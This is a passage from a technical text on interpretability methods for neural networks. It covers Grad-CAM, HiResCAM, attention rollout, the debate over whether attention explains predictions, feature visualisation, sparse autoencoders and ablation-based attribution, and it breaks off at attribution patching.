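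Zhou and colleagues tested how well the maps locate objects on the ImageNet localisation task, where plain gradients had an error rate of 46.4%. CAM's error rate was 42.9%, or 37.1% with extra rules for choosing the boxes. A similar network trained on marked object locations had an error rate of 26.7%. To use CAM, they had to remove the fully connected layers from existing networks and retrain the networks, which usually raised the classification error by one or two percentage points.

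### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM removes the need to rebuild the network. Where CAM uses the output weights, Grad-CAM uses gradients, averaged over the grid:

α_k = (1/Z) · Σ_{i,j} ∂S_c/∂A_k(i, j)

L_c = ReLU(Σ_k α_k · A_k).

The first formula gives each channel a weight for class c. The second adds up the weighted channels and sets negative values to zero. S_c can be a class score or any other differentiable quantity, such as the log probability of a caption.

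In a network built for CAM, the gradient for channel k is w_k/Z in every cell, so Grad-CAM gives the positive part of the class activation map, divided by Z. For the 2-by-2 example, the heatmap is 1 at the top left and 0 everywhere else, which leaves out the evidence against the class. If channel two had 6 at the bottom right instead of 2, the score would fall from 0.5 to −0.5, but the Grad-CAM heatmap would stay the same.

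The *Grad-CAM* paper clips negative values because they probably belong to other classes, and reports that the heatmaps locate objects less well without this step. It also reverses the sign of the gradients to produce a second heatmap, which shows the evidence against the class that the first one leaves out. In the example, this evidence is 0.5 at the bottom right.

Even a coarse heatmap can expose a shortcut. In one experiment, a network learned to tell doctors from nurses in pictures from an image search, but its accuracy on a more balanced test set was only 82%. Grad-CAM heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses to the training data, accuracy rose to 90%. Counting the men and women in the training pictures would have revealed the same imbalance,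 but the heatmaps gave the researchers a reason to check gender.

To test faithfulness, the paper compared heatmaps with occlusion on 2,510 photographs. The rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. Grad-CAM did better, but its correlation was still weak.

### What happens when software enlarges the grid

A 14-by-14 grid has one value for each 16-by-16-pixel block of a 224-by-224-pixel photograph. To draw the heatmap over the photograph, software usually fills in the pixels between cell centres with weighted averages of the neighbouring values. In the 2-by-2 example, the middle of the photograph is equally far from all four centres, so it gets a quarter of the peak value even though only the top-left cell is positive.

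The smooth outline of a Grad-CAM heatmap comes from enlarging a grid of cells to the size of the photograph, and it doesn't trace the edge of anything the network detected. The activation in a cell can also depend on an area of the photograph much larger than the block that the cell covers.

A finer grid improves localisation. When Zhou and colleagues modified GoogLeNet to keep 14 by 14 cells instead of 7 by 7, its localisation error fell from 49.3% to 43.0%, although it became slightly worse at classification. Guided Grad-CAM tries to add detail by multiplying the enlarged heatmap by the result of guided backpropagation. This can bring out the stripes of a tiger cat, but the detail comes from guided backpropagation, whose heatmaps hardly depend on what the network has learned.

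### HiResCAM

Averaging the gradients is harmless if they are the same in every cell, as in a network built for CAM. Other networks can give each cell its own weight. Suppose a network has one channel, no bias and a linear output layer that uses only the top-left cell:

| Cell | Activation | Gradient | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 6 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
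| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Grad-CAM multiplies every activation by the average gradient, 0.75. The heatmap is brightest at the bottom right, where the activation has no effect on the score.

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, corrected this by multiplying each activation by its own gradient:

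H_c(i, j) = Σ_k A_k(i, j) · ∂S_c/∂A_k(i, j).

This is gradient times input, applied to the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. If only one linear layer follows, the values add up to the class score minus the bias, and each value is the exact contribution of its cell. In the example they add up to 6, which is the score. If several layers follow, neither HiResCAM nor Grad-CAM guarantees this. For common networks that average each channel before a linear output, such as ResNets and DenseNets, the choice between the two doesn't matter at the last convolutional layer, where they differ only in whether one clips the negative values.

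Draelos and Carin also compared how the two kinds of heatmap look. They trained networks with a single linear layer after the convolutions and asked crowdworkers which heatmap in each of 250 pairs was more focused on the object. The workers chose Grad-CAM's heatmap more often for 18 of the 20 kinds of object. On one of the two networks, Grad-CAM also overlapped more with the marked outlines of the objects (31.8% versus 29.1%). HiResCAM is exact for these networks, so the workers preferred the less faithful heatmap. Draelos and Carin argue that overlap with the object should never count as evidence of a correct explanation, because a network may rely on the background, as the wolf classifier relied on snow.

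### Raw attention weights

A vision transformer cuts the photograph into patches and treats each patch as a token. In many designs, an extra token, the class token, collects information from the patches, and the classifier uses only the class token's final vector. In every layer, the class token's row of the attention matrix gives each token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Drawing the patches' weights over the photograph produces an attention map. For text, the map colours each word according to its weight.

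These weights are part of the network's computation, but they leave out much of it. Attention multiplies each weight by a value vector, so a token with a large weight contributes little if its value vector is close to zero. Each layer also has several attention heads, which compute separate sets of weights in parallel, and these may highlight different tokens. After the first layer, each token's vector also contains information from other tokens, so a large weight on the position of the word "key" in the sixth layer is not necessarily a large weight on the word itself.

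### Attention rollout

Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema (2020) proposed in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, deals with the mixing by tracing the weights back to the input. Let W_l be the attention matrix of layer l, averaged over its heads. Because each layer adds the result of attention to the token's existing vector, rollout mixes W_l equally with the identity matrix I, and then multiplies the matrices of all L layers:

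B_l = 0.5·W_l + 0.5·I

R = B_L · … · B₂ · B₁.

The entry in row i and column j of R estimates how much of token i's final vector came from input token j. The matrix product adds up all the paths through the layers from token j to token i.

In a two-layer example with two tokens, both tokens attend only to the second token in the first layer, and each attends only to itself in the second layer. Judging by the last layer's raw weights, the first token appears to have used only itself. In rollout, the first token's row is (0.5, 0.5) after the first layer, and the second layer leaves it unchanged, so rollout attributes half of the first token's final vector to the second token.

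Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small transformer that predicts whether the next verb is singular or plural, for example after "the key to the cabinets". They replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" token and measured the effect on the prediction. In the last layer, raw attention had a rank correlation of 0.29 with this effect, and rollout had 0.71. On a larger model for judging film reviews, they compared the weights with gradients instead. The correlations were 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout, so even rollout was close to useless on this model by this measure.

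The method stays simple by leaving out the value vectors and the ordinary layers between the attention layers, and by giving every head the same weight. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore interprets R as a description of how information could spread through attention, not of what happens to the tokens' vectors.

In language models that generate text, each token can also attend only to earlier ones, so the first tokens collect extra weight. Abnar and Zuidema advise correcting for this. *AtMan* (2023) introduces a method that changes attention weights and measures the effect on the output, and compares it with an adapted version of rollout on a generative model. On a question-answering dataset, average precision at finding the relevant text was 23.1 for rollout and 73.7 for AtMan.

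### Making attention maps specific to a class

Raw attention and rollout don't use the class score. Given a photograph of a cat and a dog, they produce the same heatmap whether the class is "cat" or "dog". A method that produces a separate heatmap for each class must use something that depends on the class, usually a gradient.

*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) modifies rollout so that the heatmap depends on the class being explained. The method uses a version of LRP to compute the relevance of each attention weight in each head, then multiplies that relevance by the gradient of the class score with respect to the weight. It sets negative products to zero, averages over the heads, adds the identity matrix and multiplies the resulting matrices across layers. A head that attends to the dog then contributes to the heatmap for "dog" but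 not to the one for "cat". As with Grad-CAM, dropping the negative products hides evidence against the class. *GMAR* (2025) makes a smaller change to rollout, using gradients only to weight the heads.

| Method | What it combines | Specific to a class? |
|---|---|---|
| CAM | Last-layer activations and output weights | Yes |
| Grad-CAM | Activations and averaged gradients, positive part only | Yes |
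| HiResCAM | Activations and gradients, cell by cell | Yes |
| Raw attention | Attention weights of one layer | No |
| Attention rollout | Attention weights of all layers | No |
| Chefer, Gur and Wolf | Attention relevance and gradients, positive part only | Yes |

One can also apply Grad-CAM to the patches of a vision transformer, but a transformer that classifies from its class token has no averaging step to link the map to the score. Chapagai and colleagues found that such heatmaps of chest X-rays were hardly more concentrated on the chest than a uniform colour would be.

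### Does attention explain predictions?

The dispute began with recurrent networks, which read a text word by word, carry information forward, and produce one vector per word. An attention layer on top computes a weighted average of these vectors, and the prediction depends on this average. Researchers often presented the weights as the reason for the prediction.

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) compared attention weights with other measures of each word's importance. On film reviews, the rank correlation was about 0.37 with gradients and 0.30 with the effect of leaving out each word. In a simpler network that didn't mix information between words, the correlation with gradients was about 0.65. This suggests that mixing causes much of the disagreement, since the vector at one word's position may carry information from the rest of the text.

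Second, they changed the attention weights and left the rest of the network alone. The network gave one negative review a score of 0.01, with most of the attention on "waste". They found very different weights, concentrated on "was", that gave the same score. Randomly shuffling the original weights typically changed the score by only 0.006. If the network gives the same answer whichever word it attends to, presenting "waste" as the reason is misleading.

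One exception was a network that detected diabetes in hospital notes. Moving its attention did change the prediction, probably because a few words in the notes are enough to show whether the patient has diabetes.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set selected attention weights to zero and rescaled the others. For 84% to 90% of the documents, depending on the dataset, the decision stayed the same both when they removed the item with the most attention and when they removed a random one. Redundant evidence could explain this, as it does for occlusion. They also removed items one by one, in ranked order, until the decision changed. For 10 of 16 models, ranking by gradient required fewer removals than ranking by attention in more than half of the documents, which is harder to attribute to redundancy. Ranking by attention still usually required fewer removals than a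 random order, so they called attention a noisy indicator of importance.

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that a network's attention weights come from a component trained together with the rest, so substitute weights chosen for a single text don't describe any real model. They also found some of the test cases uninformative. On two news datasets, networks that weighted all words equally did almost as well as networks with learned attention, so it is no surprise that changing the weights had little effect there.

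They then trained complete networks to imitate the original predictions with different attention. This worked, though the weights could not differ as much as Jain and Wallace's had. To find out whether the alternative weights were equally meaningful, they gave them to a simple model that looks at each word separately. The table shows its F1 score, a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
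|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Imitating network | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On three of the four tasks, the original attention was clearly more useful than the imitation, so the weights are not arbitrary and contain information about which words matter for the task. But this particular network may not have relied on those words, so the result does little to show that the weights are a faithful explanation of its predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention explains a prediction depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one, and that the existence of imitating networks should worry anyone who wants a faithful one.

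Later work narrowed the disagreement. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) changed recurrent networks so that the vectors for different words stayed more distinct. Removing far fewer of the items with the most attention was then enough to change the decision, and shuffling the weights changed the output more. Both results support the idea that mixing is the cause. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) questions using attention to get faithful importance scores for words, since gradients, LRP and occlusion exist for that purpose.

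The question is still open for today's language models. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) calls it contested and notes that the early experiments mostly used classifiers, not models that generate text. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) argues that attention weights alone can't establish what caused an output, and that finding the cause requires changing something in the network. It cites 2019 experiments in which the heads with the highest average attention weights were not necessarily the most important, and heads that mostly attended to neighbouring words were among the least important.

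Attention weights seem most useful as raw material for an explanation, as long as one checks them against the effect of real changes. The 2025 method by Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry does this with deletions.

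## Finding out what an internal unit responds to

A Grad-CAM heatmap adds up hundreds of channels to show where the evidence for a class lies, but it doesn't show what pattern each channel detects. To find out, researchers look for inputs that strongly activate a unit. They can construct such an input from scratch, find one in a collection of real images, or compare the unit's activations with concepts that people have labelled.

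### Building an image for one unit

Feature visualisation looks for the image x* that gives a chosen unit u the highest activation:

x* = argmaxₓ a_u(x).

Erhan and colleagues introduced the idea in 2009. As *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) sets out, the usual way to find such an image is gradient ascent. The search starts from random noise and repeatedly moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the activation:

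x ← x + η · ∂a_u/∂x,

where η sets the size of the step. The search usually finds a local maximum, which need not be the highest activation possible.

In the two-lamp network, the hidden unit computes ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂). At (0.5, 0.3) its activation is 0.2, and the gradient with respect to each lamp's brightness is −1. A gradient ascent step of 0.1 dims the lamps to (0.4, 0.2) and raises the activation to 0.4. If brightness can't go below zero, the search ends at (0, 0) with an activation of 1. The resulting visualisation is darkness, which is correct because the unit detects missing light. A search that starts at (1, 0.5) doesn't move, because the unit is saturated there and its gradient is zero.

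*Feature Visualization* (2017), the source of the most widely used version of the method, lists several possible targets: a unit at one position, a whole channel, a class score or a class probability. Class scores gave better pictures than probabilities, either because the search can raise a probability by suppressing the other classes or because the softmax makes the search harder.

### Why the first results look like noise

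Without further constraints, the search produces fine, repetitive patterns that activate the unit strongly but look like nonsense to a person. They seem closely related to adversarial examples, images with tiny alterations that make a network misclassify them. The cause isn't fully clear, but *Feature Visualization* attributes the patterns partly to the layers that shrink the grid of activations, because these layers leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient.

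The simplest remedy is a penalty on large pixel values. For a class c, the search then maximises

log p(c | x) − λ‖x‖²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Montavon and colleagues report that this gives mostly grey images with a few edges and patches of colour, which often still look unnatural. Another penalty, called total variation, targets differences between neighbouring pixels. Blurring the image at every step has a similar effect. Both remove noise, but they also discourage real edges.

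Random transformations shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly before each step, so only patterns that activate the unit in many positions remain. Even small transformations are very effective, especially when combined with a penalty on fine detail.

A generator network imposes a much stronger constraint. It turns a short list of numbers z into a realistic image g(z), and the search adjusts z instead of the pixels:

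max over z of log p(c | g(z)) − λ‖z‖².

The result can only be an image the generator can produce. This method gives the most realistic pictures, but it is hard to tell which details come from the network under study and which from the generator. Montavon and colleagues compared three methods on a network that classifies handwritten digits: a simple penalty, a model of how probable each image is, and a generator. The network classified all the resulting images with full certainty, but only the last two methods gave sharp, realistic digits.

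Making the generated images realistic can also hide a network's faults. If a network recognises a "7" by a smudge, a generator trained on images without the smudge won't produce it. Montavon and colleagues therefore recommend checking a network with weak constraints, such as a preference for natural colours, and using stronger ones to study a class that the network already predicts correctly.

Researchers can also change the steps of the search without changing its goal. *Feature Visualization* adjusts the image's spatial frequencies instead of its pixels, and scales them so that fine detail doesn't dominate. This changes which local maximum the search reaches, but not where the maxima are. MACO, a 2023 method, goes further and fixes the strength of each frequency at the value typical of photographs.

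### Showing real images instead

The simplest alternative to optimising an image is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and display those that activate the unit most. These images are realistic, and they can show several kinds of input the unit responds to that one optimised image would miss.

*Feature Visualization* describes a unit whose optimised image had eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. When the researchers optimised several images at once to activate the unit and differ from one another, some had no eyes and one had upward curves, which suggested that the unit detects fur. The photographs that activated the unit supported this, including one of a spoon with a texture and colour similar to dog fur.

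Photographs have the opposite weakness, because they mix what activates the unit with whatever usually accompanies it. Dogs' eyes nearly always appear in dogs' faces, so a row of dog photographs can't show which of the two matters. The selection also depends on a cut-off. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, show that a threshold tends to select images that only just exceed it, so a slightly different threshold can change the apparent meaning of a unit. They propose drawing images from

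q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(β · s(x)),

where p(x) is the probability of x among natural images, s(x) is the activation and β sets how strongly to favour high activations. In a two-dimensional simulation, this stayed closer to the original distribution than a threshold did at the same average activation. For real images, the method relies on a diffusion model, a type of image generator, so the generator can again influence the result.

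### What people learn from these images

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether feature visualisations help people predict a network's activations. Participants saw reference images that activated a channel strongly and others that activated it weakly. They then chose which of two new photographs would activate the channel strongly, so guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

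In the first experiment, with ten participants, accuracy was 82% with synthetic references, 92% with photographs, and close to chance without references. Photographs also led to higher accuracy in a second experiment with 23 participants, and experts did no better than lay people. With a single reference image, accuracy was 65% for synthetic images and 73% for photographs.

Borowski and colleagues deliberately made the task easy by choosing test photographs that produced extreme activations, so the scores are close to the best one could hope for. They tested with photographs because users need to understand how a network handles natural images. However, the test photographs look more like other photographs than like synthetic images, which may explain part of the gap.

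Participants in the two-choice design can also choose correctly by elimination, using what the unit does not respond to. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) replaced the strongly activating references with photographs of middling activation, which give little information about the unit. Participants still scored 60.0% on one network and 53.6% on another. Accounting for these baselines can reverse a comparison between networks. In an earlier study, participants scored 83% on the first network and 80% on the second, but the second score is further above its baseline. Elimination matters less for the comparison of synthetic images with photographs, where both conditions used the same network and allowed it.

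Supporters of feature visualisation argue that its real advantage is that it isolates causes. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* by asking people to predict how covering part of an image would change a unit's activation. Each question showed two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit. A square of 90 by 90 pixels covered a different place in each copy, chosen so that one copy kept as much of the activation as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants picked the copy they thought activated the unit more. The participants were 323 crowdworkers and two of the researchers.

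| What the crowdworkers saw, or which rule a program followed | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Synthetic images | 67% |
| Photographs, blurred photographs or a mixture | 66–67% |
| No reference images | 60% |
| Rule: pick the copy whose main object is less covered | 63% |
| Rule: pick the copy whose covered area had less contrast | 63% |

The synthetic images helped slightly, but no more than photographs did. Lack of effort or expertise is unlikely to explain these results, since the two researchers scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowdworkers. However, a large square is a crude intervention, and a finer one might reveal differences this experiment missed.

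### Do visualisations show how the network handles photographs?

A visualisation could help people guess what a unit responds to and still activate the unit in a way that no photograph does. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues checked for this in *Don't trust your eyes* (2024), using the final layer of Inception V1, a common image network, where each unit stands for a known class. If a "cat" visualisation shows the features the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

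They used rank correlation to compare the activations that visualisations and photographs produced in every layer. They then rescaled the result so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. Similarity was roughly 0 through the first two-thirds of the network, where a cat visualisation was no closer to photographs of cats than photographs of aeroplanes or pizzas were. It rose only in the last third.

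Some difference in the early layers is acceptable, because a drawing of a cat doesn't need the texture of a photograph. The mismatch in the middle layers is more worrying, since *Feature Visualization* describes units there as detecting parts of objects. The test covered one visualisation method on the output units of one network, so other methods may do better.

Geirhos and colleagues also asked what anyone could infer from a perfect visualisation, showing the inputs that give a unit its highest and lowest activations, along with both values. They proved that for an unknown neural network, this isn't enough to guarantee a correct prediction of the activation for a new input, or even of whether it will be closer to the maximum or the minimum. This is also true if the function is known to be monotonic or convex. A guarantee is possible for very simple functions, such as a linear function of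 one input.

Visualising the input that most activates a unit does not show how quickly the activation falls as the input moves away from it. For example, if x₁ and x₂ are the brightness of two lamps, the units ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(1 − 10x₁ − 10x₂) both reach their maximum of 1 in darkness and their minimum of 0 when both lamps are fully on. At (0.3, 0.1), however, the first unit's activation is 0.6 and the second's is 0.

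This result limits what visualisations can guarantee, but they can still be informative about the networks people actually train, as the 82% accuracy suggests. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to form hypotheses, not to confirm them. They also show that someone with access to a network can alter its visualisations while leaving its behaviour on natural images essentially unchanged, so an outside auditor shouldn't rely on them.

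### Matching real activations

Newer methods try to make the optimised image activate the network more as photographs do. VITAL (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) collects photographs of a class, or image patches that activate the chosen unit, and records the distribution of activations they cause in several layers. It then adjusts the new image until its activations have a similar distribution, rather than maximising the unit's activation. An image that repeats the same eye fifty times would not match, because it would produce far more high activations than a photograph does. For units inside the network, VITAL also weights the activations by their LRP relevance to the unit, to keep the grass behind a bird out of the visualisation of a beak detector.

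To measure how recognisable the images are, Görgün and colleagues asked CLIP, a separate network that matches images with text, to name the class:

| Images | ResNet50 | ViT-L-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 69.1% | 64.8% |
| VITAL | 66.6% | 68.2% |
| MACO | 12.9% | 3.9% |
| Method from *Feature Visualization* | 6.7% | 1.7% |

In a study with 58 participants, people also rated VITAL's images higher and described them more accurately.

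These results mainly concern plausibility. VITAL visualises a class by imitating the activations that photographs of that class produce, so we would expect the class to be easy to recognise. Matching activations across layers should also help with the test by Geirhos and colleagues, but the VITAL paper doesn't report that test. It does report a further study, following the protocol used to evaluate MACO, in which people chose between given options. VITAL's images did best there too.

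### Matching units to labelled concepts

Someone looking at a visualisation still has to decide what it shows. Network dissection, which Bau and colleagues proposed in 2017, automates this with photographs in which people have outlined objects, materials and other concepts. For each unit, it marks the area where the activation is high and compares this with the outline of each concept:

IoU = area in both / area in either.

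If a unit is active on 400 pixels, an outlined cat covers 500, and 300 pixels are in both, the intersection over union (IoU) is 300/600 = 0.5. The method labels a unit with a concept if their IoU over the whole collection exceeds a threshold.

Network dissection can only find concepts that someone has outlined in images. Colin and colleagues also object that matching a listed concept isn't the same as being understandable. A unit might respond to something that people recognise easily but isn't on the list.

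A network may also represent a concept by a combination of units. Kim and colleagues proposed concept activation vectors in 2018 as a way to find such a combination. The user supplies images that show a concept, such as stripes, and images that don't. A linear classifier is trained to separate the two sets by their activations in one layer, and its weights give a direction v that points towards the concept. The derivative of a class score along v measures how sensitive the score is to the concept.

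*Probing the Probes* (2025) creates images for these vectors by maximising the similarity between each vector and the layer's activations. A search without constraints again produces fine-grained noise. A vector's name can also be misleading. A classifier trained on photographs of boats may learn to recognise water, and the user would then measure the network's sensitivity to water under the label "boat".

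### Units that respond to unrelated things

Some units respond to several unrelated things. One unit shown in *Feature Visualization* responds to the faces of cats and foxes, and also to car bodies. Such units are called polysemantic, a term associated with *Zoom In* (2020).

A common explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that networks represent more features than they have units. Suppose two units have activations of (1, 0) for a cat, (0, 1) for a fox and (1, 1) for a car. Each unit responds to a car and to one of the animals, so neither can be interpreted alone, but together they distinguish all three. This encoding fails if a cat and a fox appear together, because their combined activations are (1, 1), the same as for a car. It therefore works well only if few features are present at once.

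A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this mixing. It is a small network trained on the activations a of one layer, and it usually has many more units than that layer:

z = ReLU(W₁a + b₁), â = W₂z + b₂.

Training adjusts the weights to minimise ‖a − â‖² + λ Σⱼ|zⱼ|. The first term makes the output â resemble the original activations a, and the second keeps most of the candidate features zⱼ at zero. In the example, an autoencoder with features for cats, foxes and cars could describe (1, 1) as a car or as a cat plus a fox. The penalty favours the car because it needs only one active feature. This is usually correct, but wrong for the photograph with both animals.

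The penalty also weakens features that are present but faint. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) describes a common alternative, the Top-k autoencoder, which keeps only the k largest values. Colin and colleagues set k to 38 and gave their autoencoder ten times as many features as the original layer had units.

### How understandable the new features are

Sparse autoencoders began as a tool for language models. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) notes that they are harder to evaluate on images, partly because there is little complex image data in which the correct concepts are known. One existing metric, the Monosemanticity Score, measures how similar the images that most strongly activate a feature are to each other.

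Colin and colleagues tested features from six vision transformers on people. Participants saw an optimised image, nine photographs and heatmaps of where the feature was active. They then either clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph or described the feature in words. The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 participants.

| Network | Clicking score (chance = 50) | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence (1–5) |
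|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, trained on labels | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S, trained on labels | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

People understood the features well above chance, but features from the four general-purpose networks at the bottom of the table scored lower than those from ViT-B, the label-trained network of the same size. People were most confident about DINOv2's features, yet those features had the lowest scores for clicking and agreement, so asking people whether they understand a feature is a poor test of whether they do. Features confined to a small part of the image were easier to understand.

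Six networks seem too few to support Colin and colleagues' conclusion that a network's performance and its interpretability are unrelated. The correlation between image-classification accuracy and the clicking score was −0.48, and a real trade-off of that size could easily fail to reach significance in such a small sample.

A second autoencoder may not find the same features as the first. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that an autoencoder can function well even if its features are not reproducible, and it cites earlier work in which autoencoders trained on the same data learned different features. A feature that people can name may therefore come from only one of several ways to divide up the same activations.

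### Letting language models name the units

Large networks have too many units for people to inspect one by one, so researchers now use language models to describe them. LINE, by Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026), works like a guessing game:

1. It starts with a list of concepts and how strongly each one activates the unit.
2. A language model reads the list and proposes a new concept.
3. An image generator draws five pictures of that concept.
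4. The network processes the pictures, and the unit's average activation becomes the concept's score.

After ten rounds and a final attempt at a more general label, LINE returns the concept with the highest score. For one unit, the starting list included "pool table" and "dumbbell", and the search arrived at "weightlifting". The language model supplied the winning label for about a quarter of the units, and the original vocabulary supplied the rest.

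Zaigrajew and colleagues compared LINE with three earlier methods on 100 units from each of six networks. The AUC is the probability that a generated picture of the labelled concept activates the unit more than a control image does, so 0.5 is chance. The last column shows how closely the unit's activation on real images matches each image's fit to the label.

| Method | AUC | Correlation on real images |
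|---|---|---|
| LINE | 0.95 | 0.047 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.84 | 0.024 |
| INVERT | 0.82 | 0.024 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.76 | 0.041 |

An AUC of 0.95 means that LINE's labels are very good at naming something that activates the unit. The test favours LINE because both use the same image generator. LINE's score fell when it used a different generator, but stayed above the other methods' scores. A software bug put Describe-and-Dissect at a disadvantage on the transformers.

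The best of the four correlations is only 0.047, so the label predicts very little about how the unit's activation varies across ordinary images. The correlation may be low because most photographs contain nothing related to a given label. Like an optimised image, a label can show what activates a unit strongly, but not how the unit behaves the rest of the time.

In a more direct test, the researchers used a generative model to remove the labelled object from photographs. Removing a volcano or a steam train reduced the corresponding unit's activation to almost zero. In other cases, the model failed to remove the object or introduced artefacts, so it was unclear whether the label was wrong. LINE may also identify only one of the concepts that a polysemantic unit responds to. It needs an image generator that can draw the concept, and such a generator may not exist for specialised material such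 as medical scans.

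## Measuring how much internal units contribute to a prediction

A unit can respond strongly to an input and still have no effect on the answer. *Circuits Updates* (2026), a set of research notes from Anthropic, gives an example. Researchers asked a language model for the colour of grass, in one word. Two sparse features, similar to those of a sparse autoencoder, became active on the same token of the question. Both seemed to mean "green", judging by the texts that activated them most. Suppressing the first changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing the second had no effect. The second feature was related to the numerical codes that programmers use for colours. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green instead, suppressing this feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

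Feature visualisation and similar methods show what a unit responds to. Finding out whether the unit affected a particular prediction requires changing it and observing the output, or estimating the effect of such a change.

### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation sets a unit's activation to zero, or to its average over many inputs, and runs the rest of the network as usual. Activation patching replaces the unit's activation with the one it had on a different input. In both cases, the change in the output measures the unit's effect.

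The two-lamp network has one hidden unit, h = ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), and its output is 1 − h. With the lamps at (1, 0.5), h is 0 and the output is 1. There are several ways to intervene on h:

| Intervention on h | New value of h | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Set to its average over the four on-off combinations of these two lamps, where it is 1, 0, 0.5 and 0 | 0.375 | 0.625 | −0.375 |
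| Copy from the run with both lamps off | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Setting h to zero has no effect because the unit was already off. But the dial reads 1 because the unit is off, so a value of zero here doesn't mean "absent". The baseline problem therefore also arises inside the network. Patching at least makes the comparison explicit, though the result still depends on the second input. For example, copying h from the run with only the first lamp on changes nothing, because h is also 0 in that run.

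Patching also works in the opposite direction. Copying h = 0 from the lit run into the dark run raises the output from 0 to 1, so this activation alone is enough to restore the full answer. This tests whether a unit is sufficient, whereas removing the unit tests whether it is necessary. The two tests can give different results when a network has more than one way to reach the same answer.

### When other units take over

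Suppose a network's output is a + b, where b = ReLU(1 − a). When a is 1, b is 0 and a supplies the whole output. If we set a to 0, b rises to 1 and the output stays at 1, so ablation measures a's contribution as zero. If we instead hold b at its original value of 0 while removing a, the output falls to 0. Both results are correct, because the first includes b's compensation for the loss of a, while the second measures only a's direct contribution.

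Trained networks have backup components. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how the language model GPT-2 Small completes a sentence with the right person's name. When they removed the attention heads that copy the name to the output, other heads did some of the copying instead.

Normalisation layers produce a milder form of compensation in any transformer. Suppose two units write 3 and 4 into separate entries of a token's vector, and normalisation divides the vector by its length, which is 5. A later layer that adds the two entries gets 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4. Removing the first unit reduces the length to 4, so the second entry becomes 1. The sum falls by only 0.4, although the first unit was contributing 0.6.

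Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, found a related problem in an image generator. Such models tend to give an object its usual colour even when the prompt specifies another, such as a white stop sign. For eight prompts of this kind, the model produced the specified colour in 36.2% of images. Suppressing an internal feature that is active on red regions raised this to 56.2%, and also suppressing three features linked to typically red objects raised it to 82.1%. The first intervention alone would have made the network's preference for red look much harder to remove than it was. The experiment doesn't show whether the three extra features became more important once the first was suppressed or had been promoting red all along. The intervention was also much stronger than ablation, since it multiplied each activation by −80.

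If removing a unit has a small effect, that is therefore weak evidence that the unit plays a small role, unless the researcher has also tried removing it together with other units likely to compensate for its loss. A large network has too many combinations of units to test thoroughly.

### Estimating the effect with gradients

Testing units one at a time takes a separate run for each, and large models have millions of units. Conductance and attribution patching estimate the effects of many units at once.

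Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan proposed conductance in 2018. It applies Integrated Gradients to a hidden unit, whose activation h changes as α takes the input from the baseline to its actual value. Conductance multiplies each small change in h by the gradient of the output with respect to the unit, and adds up the products:

Cond(h) = ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂h) · (dh/dα) dα.

If all information passes through one layer, the conductances of its units add up to f(x) − f(x′), so completeness holds inside the network too. In the two-lamp network, h falls from 1 to 0 while the gradient stays at −1, so h has a conductance of 1, equal to the full rise in the output. But conductance doesn't solve the problem of backup units. In the a + b example, raising a from 0 to 1 lowers b by the same amount, so the total gradient and the conductance of a are both 0.

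Attribution patching estimates the result of activation patching:

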